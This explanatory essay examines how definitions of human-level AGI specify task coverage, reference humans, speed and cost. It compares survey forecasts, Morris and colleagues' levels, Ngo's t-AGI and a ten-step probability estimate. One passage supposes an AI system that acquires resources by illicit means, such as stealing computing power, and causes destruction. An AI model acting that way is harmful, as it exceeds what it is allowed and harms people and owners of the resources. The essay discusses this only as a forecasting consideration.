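# Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence, Defined by Task Coverage and Speed

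## What a definition of human-level AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, unlike a program that only plays chess or only recognises faces. "Human-level" adds the requirement that the system do this work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and forecasters define the term differently, and the differences can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that AI researchers in one survey forecast 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

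Most definitions count only cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "cognitive" to mean non-physical, so drafting a contract counts but loading a dishwasher does not. Learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help also count. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, instead proposed a test that includes physical tasks, in which a machine has to walk into an average American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the exclusion of physical tasks unexplained and argue that preferring the mental over the physical is a value judgement. Morris and colleagues do remark that robotics lags behind the rest of AI. That is a fair reason to measure physical skill separately, but it hardly shows that physical skill is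 not part of human intelligence.

A definition of human-level AGI has to specify how many cognitive tasks the system must be able to do (its task coverage), which person or group it must match (the reference human), how fast it must work, and how much it may cost to run.

Without a requirement for task coverage, a definition of human-level AGI could include a pocket calculator. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers more reliably than any mathematician, almost instantly and for almost no money, so it would meet any requirement for reference human, speed and cost. Nobody thinks it is an AGI, because it only does arithmetic. IBM's Deep Blue was similarly narrow. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that it beat the world chess champion but could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially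 reprogrammed it. Combining many narrow programs does not obviously help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?* describes a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs available and is superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most.

The calculator also illustrates the speed condition. A person with pencil and paper can get the same product, but takes several minutes longer. Without a speed condition, a definition would treat the two as equals at multiplication, and would treat a machine that needs a year to answer an email as the equal of an office worker. Cost raises a similar issue. A system that did a lawyer's work for a million dollars an hour would have the ability but would not replace any lawyers. Whether it should count depends on the definition's purpose. Morris and colleagues want to record what a system could do,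 whether or not anyone deploys it, while someone forecasting wages would care a great deal about the price.

### Three senses of speed

"Fast" can refer to serial speed, completion time or throughput. Serial speed is the rate at which one worker, or one running copy of a program, takes one step after another. Suppose a translator at an agency has a serial speed of 500 words an hour, and everybody involved works round the clock. She needs 12 hours to translate a 6,000-word contract, a reviser needs 4, and the client takes 24 to answer a query about a technical term, so the completion time is 40 hours. If the agency employs 100 such translators, with enough revisers to keep up, its throughput is 1.2 million words a day, or 200 contracts.

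If the agency hires another 100 translators and enough revisers to match, throughput doubles but the client still waits 40 hours. If every translator works twice as fast instead, throughput also doubles, but the contract takes 34 hours, a saving of only 15%. An infinitely fast translator would reduce the time to 28 hours. The agency could also split the contract among twelve translators and have a draft in an hour, but the reviser would then have to reconcile their choices of terms. So even if a machine's serial speed is a hundred times a person's, that figure can be a very poor guide to when the work will be finished.

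Comparisons between computers and brains need to separate serial speed from throughput, because the two measures can rank them in opposite orders. Nils Nilsson's 2008 Stanford lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, give the usual contrast as part of the sceptics' case against treating the brain as a computer. They list the computer as mainly serial, at 10⁹ operations a second, and the brain as highly parallel, at 10³ operations a second with 10¹⁴ neurons. On those figures the computer has a million times the serial speed, but if all the neurons work at once, the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, a hundred million times the computer's total. The usual estimate is nearer 10¹¹ neurons, which still leaves the brain ahead by a factor of a hundred thousand. These numbers are rough, an "operation" is not the same thing in a neuron as in a chip, and chips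 have since become highly parallel.

### How early definitions filled the slots

Morris and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need one, such as managing a mine, flying an airplane, or planning a battle. His definition therefore covers a very wide range of tasks, includes speed, and uses the human brain as the standard rather than any particular worker. It doesn't include cost, although Gubrud cites roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolation that computers would overtake brains per unit of cost within a few decades.

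It is less clear which speed Gubrud had in mind, since his argument draws on all three. Electronic components pass signals a million times faster than neurons, which bears on serial speed. A computer takes no breaks and does not tire, so it finishes sooner. People can also increase throughput by copying it, since a copy doesn't need a twenty-year education and only manufacturing limits the number of copies. Gubrud concludes that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability. The signal speeds are the weakest support for this, because fast components produce fast thinking only if the machine needs a comparable number of steps for each thought, and nobody in 1997 knew how many it would need. Tirelessness and copying are much safer premises because they hold for almost any software.

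Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists from 2001, used it without reference to the brain or to speed. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, describe this AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They add that this wording leaves open which tasks and which people. It also leaves open how long the machine may take. They object to Gubrud's definition because a system need not resemble a brain to perform well, and the success of today's language models supports this. That objection applies to "complexity" but gives no reason to drop speed, which an observer can measure from outside the system.

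In a 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints the core of the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample, drawn from a public list of job classifications, includes computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor. The test is more specific than most definitions because it includes physical work and measures coverage as a number between zero and one.

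Nilsson's test has no explicit condition on speed or cost. The word "acceptably" probably implies some minimum speed, since no restaurant would keep a dishwasher who spent an hour on each plate, but that minimum would differ for every job, and Nilsson did not state any. According to MIRI, he later relaxed the test to require only the capability to automate the jobs, partly because many of them will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

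The employment test has an odd reference human, because no single person does all the jobs it covers. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those things, which is true of humanity collectively. MIRI suggests turning the test into a long series of vocational exams, one per job, and concedes that this is a bit unfair because probably nobody alive could pass them all. It argues that a gifted person with a lifetime to train for each job might pass nearly all of them, and that an AGI with faster thinking and no need for sleep could train itself much sooner. This argument brings speed back into the definition, as speed of learning.

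Company definitions since then have mostly kept Nilsson's focus on work but narrowed its scope. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reserves the term in its briefing *AGI* for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. The months describe the size of the project, and the definition again doesn't specify how quickly the AI must finish it.

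### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade performance and generality on separate axes instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. This lets them classify both a system that is superb at one thing and a system that is passable at nearly everything.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | human workers behind a computer interface (Amazon Mechanical Turk) |
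| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
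| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The examples reflect 2023, but the structure has lasted better. Its most important detail is the word "skilled". From level 2 up, the percentiles count only adults who have the skill in question, so the table compares a system's English prose with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction matters little for common skills but a great deal for rare ones. The median adult cannot translate Finnish into Korean at all, while the median among those who can is a capable translator.

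A Competent AGI must reach that median on most cognitive tasks. No living person does this, since nobody is at once an average tax lawyer, an average radiologist, an average Finnish translator and so on through most of the list. A system at this level is therefore already superhuman in breadth, and "Competent" describes only its skill at each task.

In the grid, Morris and colleagues place Legg's usage at Competent and OpenAI's charter nearer to Exceptional, so two people who both say "AGI" may be talking about the 50th and the 99th percentile. "Most tasks" has no numerical threshold, and there is no agreed list of tasks to count, which Morris and colleagues acknowledge when they call for a standard benchmark. The grid also has no column for speed or cost. Other definitions include one or the other: surveys of AI researchers define the goal as machines that are both better and cheaper than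 workers, one proposal gives the human experts a time limit, and a definition from psychometrics scores speed as a separate ability.

### Is "human" a usable comparator?

All of this assumes that there is a human standard to compare machines with. Majumdar (2026) rejects this assumption in *The Relativity of AGI*. People differ by upbringing, education, culture and available tools, and there is no standard mix of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. Humans are also not general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and do well at tasks their surroundings have trained them for, such as inferring what someone implies in conversation. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

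His replacement is the statement AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is the family of tasks, μ is the distribution that weights the tasks, and Π is the measure of performance. B is a budget that covers computation, memory, number of attempts, clock time and tool use. A claim that A is an AGI is neither true nor false until T, μ, Π and B are specified. There are then at least two ways to score generality. One is the average performance over the tasks, and the other is the highest score θ that the system reaches on all but a small share δ of them.

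The choice between the two scores can change which system ranks higher. Suppose there are a hundred equally weighted tasks. One system scores 1.0 on ninety of them and zero on the other ten, while a second scores 0.8 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.9 to 0.8. On the other score, with δ at 5%, the first gets zero and the second gets 0.8. With δ at 10%, the first gets 1.0, but it falls back to zero if one percent of the weight moves from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. Majumdar proves a general result of this kind, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy the property. This is a reason to be wary of any definition that requires competence at "nearly all tasks" without listing them.

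Majumdar's argument does not rule out human comparators, though, because a definition can name its reference group. "The 50th percentile of adults who have the skill" is a good standard for a varied population. Majumdar's own result is that claims about AGI are undefined without explicit indexing, and a named reference group is part of the index, so "human-level" is incomplete on its own.

Even when a definition names the group of humans to compare against, practical problems remain. Adams and colleagues thought human ability so varied that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible, so they settled for a rough goal like Nilsson's. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that exams designed for people rely on candidates having the basic features of human intelligence. A bar exam can omit much of what a lawyer needs because nearly every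 human who passes already has it, but a machine that passes might not. The definition also has to specify how long the human gets. A mathematician with a month to check a proof is much harder to match than one with ten minutes, so a percentile of skilled adults means little without a time limit.

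## Every task, better and more cheaply: the expert-survey definition

Surveys of AI researchers have to define human-level AGI in a sentence or two, since few respondents will read a page of conditions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for their survey and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms would have associated the questionnaire with particular camps, and "human-level" because they thought it would provoke resistance.

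AI Impacts, a forecasting project led by Katja Grace, later used the same name for a much more demanding standard. AI Impacts (2014) gives its surveys' definition, under which HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

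Both definitions measure a machine by the work it can do, as Nilsson's employment test does, but the AI Impacts definition is much stricter. A system that could replace accountants, drivers and most other workers, but not nurses, could qualify under Müller and Bostrom's wording. It would not qualify under the AI Impacts wording, which excludes a system if people still do even one task better or more cheaply.

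Even "most" is ambiguous, as Müller and Bostrom admitted afterwards, because it could mean most professions or the professions in which most people work. Suppose a country has a hundred professions, and ten of them employ 60% of the workforce. A machine that could do only those ten would qualify by the number of workers but fall far short by the number of professions. It is also unclear which humans the machine should be compared with. One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is. The complaint was fair, because the definition, unlike that of Morris and colleagues, doesn't limit the comparison to people who have the skill. The AI Impacts phrase "human workers" is better because it refers to people who do the task, but it doesn't specify whether the machine must beat the average worker or the best one.

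Neither definition has a speed condition, and the cost condition doesn't replace one. A machine that took a month to translate a contract perfectly for two dollars would be better and cheaper than a human translator, but useless to a client who had to sign within a week. "Better" probably includes speed for tasks like live interpreting, where a late answer is worthless. For other tasks, respondents had to decide how long the machine may take.

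### At any cost, or at the price of a human

AI Impacts points out that people use "human-level AI" both for AI that can do what a human does at any cost and speed, and for AI that can replace a human because it is as cheap and works in the same situations. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, adds that the first kind could plausibly exist years before the second. She thinks people often imagine the two arriving together because they have never distinguished them.

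Which meaning matters depends on the prediction. AI Impacts considers "at any cost" the relevant meaning for questions about how people will respond to human-level AI, and about whether such a system would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. A single machine that cost ten billion dollars a year to run could be enough to alarm governments, and a system that stole its computing power would not pay the market price. "At human cost" is the relevant meaning for predictions about jobs and very fast economic growth. It also matters for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, if it happens through legitimate development. A company is unlikely to replace its researchers with AI that costs much more.

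The delay between expensive and affordable human-level AI depends partly on speed. AI Impacts observed that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which would suggest a short delay, but it warned that an early system might also be much slower than a person. Suppose a system costs ten times an architect's hourly rate, and running costs halve every two years. If it draws as fast as the architect, it will match her price in a little under seven years. If it takes fifty times as long, each drawing will initially cost 500 times as much, and the system will take about eighteen years to match her price. The client will still wait fifty times as long for each drawing unless the system has also become faster.

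The survey definition of HLMI is a human-cost definition, but slightly stricter, because the machine has to be cheaper than a worker, not just as cheap. It also has to do the task better, so HLMI could arrive well after the events that people associate with it. AI Impacts gives the example of AI that replaces every hairdresser with slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. On a literal reading, HLMI would not have arrived, because the machines would not be cutting hair "better" than people did.

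### How the wording moves the forecasts

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they invited replied. Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. The overall median for a 50% chance was 2040, but this date depends a good deal on who replied. The median was also 2040 among the 72 respondents polled as attendees of AGI conferences, but it was between 2048 and 2050 in each of the other three groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association and the field's most-cited authors.

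AI Impacts recruits more systematically, writing to every author it can reach from leading AI publication venues (two at first, six since 2023). According to its *FAQ*, it also pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague, so that the replies don't come mainly from people with strong views about AI risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers recruited this way, about 15% of those contacted. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds are comparable.

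A fourth round followed in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that 2,052 people responded to 19,874 invitations, and that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

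In each round, AI Impacts has asked some respondents for the date of HLMI, which covers every task, and others for the date of the full automation of labor. Labor is fully automated when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates below are the years in which the forecast chance reaches 50%. The 2016 dates come from Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 2022 and 2023 dates for all occupations come from Sarma and colleagues, and the rest come from Portfolio.

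| Survey held | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In all four rounds, respondents put full automation of labor decades later than HLMI. This gap is very strange. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. Alexander notes that Grace herself described the questions as different ways of asking the same thing.

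Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The wording doesn't support this, because it refers to machines that people *could* build. A more likely cause is the order of the questions. The question about all occupations comes after a list of questions about particular ones, including AI researcher, so respondents have just been thinking about hard cases. Alexander's explanation is that many of these researchers had never considered the matter and formed an opinion on the spot, when small changes of wording can have big effects. The latest round's organisers say the reason for the gap is unclear, but that the definitions and how they asked the questions may account for part of it.

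In 2023 the two groups of respondents differed much less about how soon the milestone might come than about how long it might take. The pooled forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, only ten years later.

A subtler difference is that some respondents name the year in which the chance reaches 50%, while others give the chance for a fixed year. Alexander reports that in 2016, respondents asked for a year said 2020 for an image classification task, while those asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing effects can shift dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

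The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how an analyst fits a continuous probability distribution to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gives, then aggregates the distributions. Both steps involve judgement calls. The choice of average can also matter a lot. In Müller and Bostrom's simpler data, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few respondents chose very distant years. The mean would have been even later if it had included the seven people who answered "never".

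This suggests treating any single date as a rough estimate, as AI Impacts also recommends. The change over time is probably more trustworthy, since the questions stayed nearly the same. Respondents put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier. But that shift is only about a third of the gap that question wording produced in 2024 alone.

Other forecasts define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the institute ran in April and May 2026. The respondents were AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The survey defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for its arrival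 was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. This definition concerns the quality of the work, so the machine's speed matters only as far as speed counts in judging a professional.

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. A forecaster who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach 50% only some years later. That 50% date is later than the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical tasks. Wording alone can't explain the gap, since exempting physical work should make AGI come sooner, but the two surveys also asked different kinds of people.

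Metaculus, a site that scores its users' predictions, replaces the general definition with a short list of tests. As Alexander describes its two most popular questions, the "easy" one requires an AI that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The "hard" one requires an AI that can give expert answers in every subject, pass programming job interviews and build a Lego model. Both also require the AI to pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for the easy version and October 2032 for the hard one.

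The tests imply that the AI must work at least as fast as a human, since a judge in a Turing test would notice if each reply took an hour, and the SAT is timed. Neither question seems to require superhuman speed or a low price. The lists make it fairly easy to decide whether an AI has qualified, but they cover only a small sample of human work, so a system could meet every item on the hard list and still be unable to run a small shop. Alexander considers both versions less demanding than the AI Impacts definition.

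Looser definitions give earlier dates still. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, also by Alexander, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He forecasts adoption separately, with a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a definition that requires only "a wide range" of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists. The sample is tiny, but hardly anyone could say that if the definition required AGI to do every task better and more cheaply.

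These forecasts come from different people at different times, so they don't measure the effect of the definition by itself. The AI Impacts comparison comes closest, because the organisers assign the questions to respondents at random.

### The uneven-skills argument

Grace's 2015 post gives another reason to be careful with the term "human-level". If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, by the time the last one reaches human level, others will be far past it. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than people at arithmetic. A machine at least as good as people at everything would be what we usually think of as extremely superhuman, although the term suggests one that competes with people on an even footing.

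In a hypothetical example, a machine has five skills, which today are at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4 and 20 times human level, and each level doubles every year.

| Skill | Today | After 1 year | After 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| E | 20 | 40 | 200 |

A skill that starts at level s reaches s × 2ᵗ after t years. Skill A needs to grow tenfold, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years, and every other skill also grows tenfold in that time. When the machine becomes "human-level" at everything, it is 5 to 200 times human level at four out of five skills.

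The size of this overshoot doesn't depend on how fast AI improves if every skill improves at the same rate. If the skills doubled every ten years, skill A would take 33 years to reach human level, and the others would again stand at 5, 10, 40 and 200 times human level, because the ratios between them never change. An uneven start is enough to produce the overshoot, but different rates of improvement can make it more extreme. If skill A doubled only every two years while the rest doubled every year, it would take 6.6 years to catch up, and the others would by then stand at 50, 100, 400 and 2,000 times human level.

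The overshoot depends heavily on the coverage rule. If four skills out of five are enough, the machine qualifies after one year, when skill B reaches human level and only skills D and E far exceed it. If three are enough, it qualifies today. So the argument applies fully to the AI Impacts wording and much less to Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions".

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. If a machine's skills are uneven, those answers don't apply to HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because a machine that does every task better than human workers might greatly surpass them at most tasks from the start.

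There is good evidence that AI skills are uneven. When Alexander graded the survey's list of milestones in 2023, AI could write a high school history essay but couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans or beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds. It is also hard to predict which skills will lag. Experts in the 2022 survey expected AI to master Angry Birds sooner than any other task. Across the whole list, Alexander puts the correlation between the order they expected and what AI actually achieved at only 0.1 to 0.2. This is a serious problem for forecasts of HLMI, because machines don't reach it until they can do the last remaining task.

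The argument weakens if skills rise together. If a single defect, such as poor long-term memory, holds back all the skills that are below human level, fixing it might bring them to human level at about the same time, without the long wait in which the strong skills pull further ahead. This is plausible. Alexander's list of reasons why AGI might come late includes the possibility that continuous learning and memory are a bottleneck.

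It also weakens if skills saturate. A program that transcribes clear speech can't be more than 100% accurate, and a good typist is already close to that. If skills B, C and D topped out at four times human level, they would all be at 4 when skill A caught up, and only skill E would be spectacular. But speed and price needn't saturate when quality does. The transcription program could keep getting faster and cheaper long after it stopped making mistakes, so the overshoot might be mainly in how quickly and cheaply the machine works.

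Another problem is that "20 times human level" has a clear meaning for speed or cost but not for most other things. Nobody knows what it would mean to be twenty times as good at comforting a patient, for example. And if a machine can't do a task at all, its level is zero, and doubling zero still gives zero. Somebody has to invent the skill first, and the table doesn't show how long that takes.

Even a real overshoot needn't make the machine very powerful at jobs that use all its skills. Suppose the levels in the table are speeds, and a job takes a person five hours, one on each skill. Today the machine needs 13.3 hours, ten of them for skill A. When skill A reaches human speed, the machine needs about 80 minutes for the whole job, 60 of them for skill A. It is then a little under four times as fast as the person, although one of its skills is at 200.

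### "Competitive with a human"

An alternative is to call a machine human-level when it is competitive with a human overall, with some superhuman talents and some gaps. This sounds closer to what people have in mind and would avoid the odd result that the first human-level machine is vastly superhuman. AI Impacts rejects it because it is hard to define meaningfully. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman. A machine that equals a person in value may also have none of the traits that make human-level AI interesting, such as agency, superior cognitive abilities or a tendency to drive people out of work.

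When we compare the machine with people overall, the date it becomes competitive depends on how we combine the five skills. Their ordinary average is already 5.1 times human level, and by that measure the machine became competitive more than two years ago. If we use the time it needs for the five-hour job, it will match people in about 1.4 years. Under the strict rule, it will take 3.3 years. Majumdar's comparison of averages with near-universal scores raises the same difficulty, and no choice of average seems obviously right.

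There are good reasons for a strict rule, but AI Impacts itself warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before the AI is technically human-level. In the example, a business that needs only skills D and E could replace its staff today. HLMI is a reasonable name for the end of a process, but AI could start to disrupt work or become dangerous before then.

### A forecast that multiplies ten conditions

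A forecast becomes very pessimistic when the definition of AGI requires nearly complete task coverage and also sets conditions on cost, robots and deployment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI roughly as an AI that people could "quickly and affordably" train to do almost every task of economic or strategic value, for no more than about what a human costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and split its arrival into ten steps. They give each step a percentage chance of happening by 2043, given that the earlier steps have happened.

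| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry invents cheap, good robots and makes them at scale | 60% |
| Industry massively expands production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail progress | 90% |
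| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had estimates between about 10% and 45%.

This definition includes speed of learning, not speed of work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that machines will learn faster than people at only 40%, because people learn many skills over years of repeated attempts and feedback, and a machine that had to practise in real time would be no quicker. That may be too pessimistic, because a machine needs to learn a trade only once. Slow learning would delay the first robot plumber, but its owner could then copy it without training each new one.

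The running-cost step has the lowest estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within fifteen years. An AGI would then have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation, which they consider possible but unlikely. However, their figure for the brain is a thousand to ten thousand times the 10¹⁷ operations a second implied by Nilsson's slides. If the lower figure were right, the expected hardware improvement alone would be about enough.

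Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raise the obvious objection that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a small number. If every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%. They reply that this is a fault only if they have overlooked alternative routes or failed to adjust each estimate for the success of earlier steps, and they believe they have done neither. They do increase their estimates of the risks of war and regulation on the assumption that AGI is on its way, and they assume that the prospect of AGI would speed up construction of chip factories and power plants. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgement, and errors in the same direction on all ten steps would compound.

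The estimate also depends heavily on the definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpret the contest as requiring deployment at scale by 2043, although its wording doesn't explicitly say so, while AI Impacts tells its survey respondents to ignore adoption. If we drop the steps for running cost, robots and mass production, and leave the other seven probabilities unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to 9%. This calculation is rough because their estimates for the later steps assume success at the ones we removed. But 9% is close to the bottom of the judges' range, and it is the probability of something Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly treat as a much lower bar, an AGI that is expensive to run and does no physical work.

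## Comparing machines with experts who have limited time

A machine that can do every task but one does not meet the AI Impacts definition. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) uses a graded scale instead. It defines a "t-AGI" as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task, where t can be one second or longer. Experts are harder to outperform when t is longer, because most of them do better work when they aren't rushed.

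Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, lists the kinds of task on which a system would have to beat experts at each level.

| Time the expert has | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising an object in a picture, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
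| 1 day | negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | founding a startup, writing an operating system, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | basically everything |

Ngo stops at a year because people can almost always split a longer project, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. One commenter disagreed, since it takes more than a year to learn higher mathematics from scratch or to become a surgeon. This objection seems right, because medical students have to complete each year of training themselves, and in order.

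The definition compares machines with experts because most people have barely tried most tasks. Ngo doubts that beating "most humans" at chess or coding is well defined. Morris and colleagues count only skilled adults for a similar reason.

Because the definition requires a system to beat experts only on "most" tasks, a system can qualify while falling short on some. Suppose there are a hundred tasks. On forty, the system beats experts given a day; on another twenty, it beats experts given an hour; and on the rest, it beats only experts given a minute. It therefore beats experts given an hour on sixty tasks, which makes it a 1-hour AGI even though it is far below that level on the other forty. The uneven-skills argument has less force here than against HLMI, because a system can qualify before its worst skills catch up.

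### Only the human has a time limit

Suppose a lawyer has an hour to give an opinion on a contract. One system writes a better opinion in ten seconds, and another writes an equally good one after running for a week. Both beat the lawyer by Ngo's definition, which limits the human's time but not the machine's. So t, the human's time limit, measures how difficult the tasks are but gives very little information about the machine's speed.

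Ngo deliberately leaves out the machine's time. He suggests that a principled version would ask what fraction of the world's computing power the system needs, but he thinks a negligible fraction will almost always be enough once a system can do the task at all. This is plausible for a legal opinion, but it is less helpful to someone who needs the opinion today, because a system can use very little of the world's computing power and still be slow. A commenter proposed also stating the machine's power and running time, as w watts for h hours, which would supply part of the budget that Majumdar requires.

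To describe systems beyond any individual, Ngo defines a (t, n)-AGI as one that beats any group of n people working together for time t. By "superintelligence" he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Another commenter pointed out that eight billion people couldn't practically collaborate on anything for a year. The value of extra people also varies greatly by task. A thousand engineers can design an airliner in a few years, which one engineer can't do, but a thousand editors with one second each will hardly judge a sentence better than one good editor.

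Ngo also expects that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take time t. For example, the first system to beat experts who have 100 minutes would be far better than anyone at one-minute tasks. This prediction resembles the uneven-skills argument, except that the machine's lead depends on the length of the task instead of the subject. It is most convincing for tasks with no obvious ceiling on quality, such as choosing a chess move. It can't be true of judging whether a simple sentence is grammatical, because people already do that with almost no errors.

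### A month of research and a month of summarising

In the comments on Ngo's post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the length of a task matters less than what the person does during it. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, if someone suggested a less powerful laser, he could list the consequences within seconds, even if nobody had raised that question before. His answer relied on concepts that he had spent weeks building and that didn't exist anywhere on the internet.

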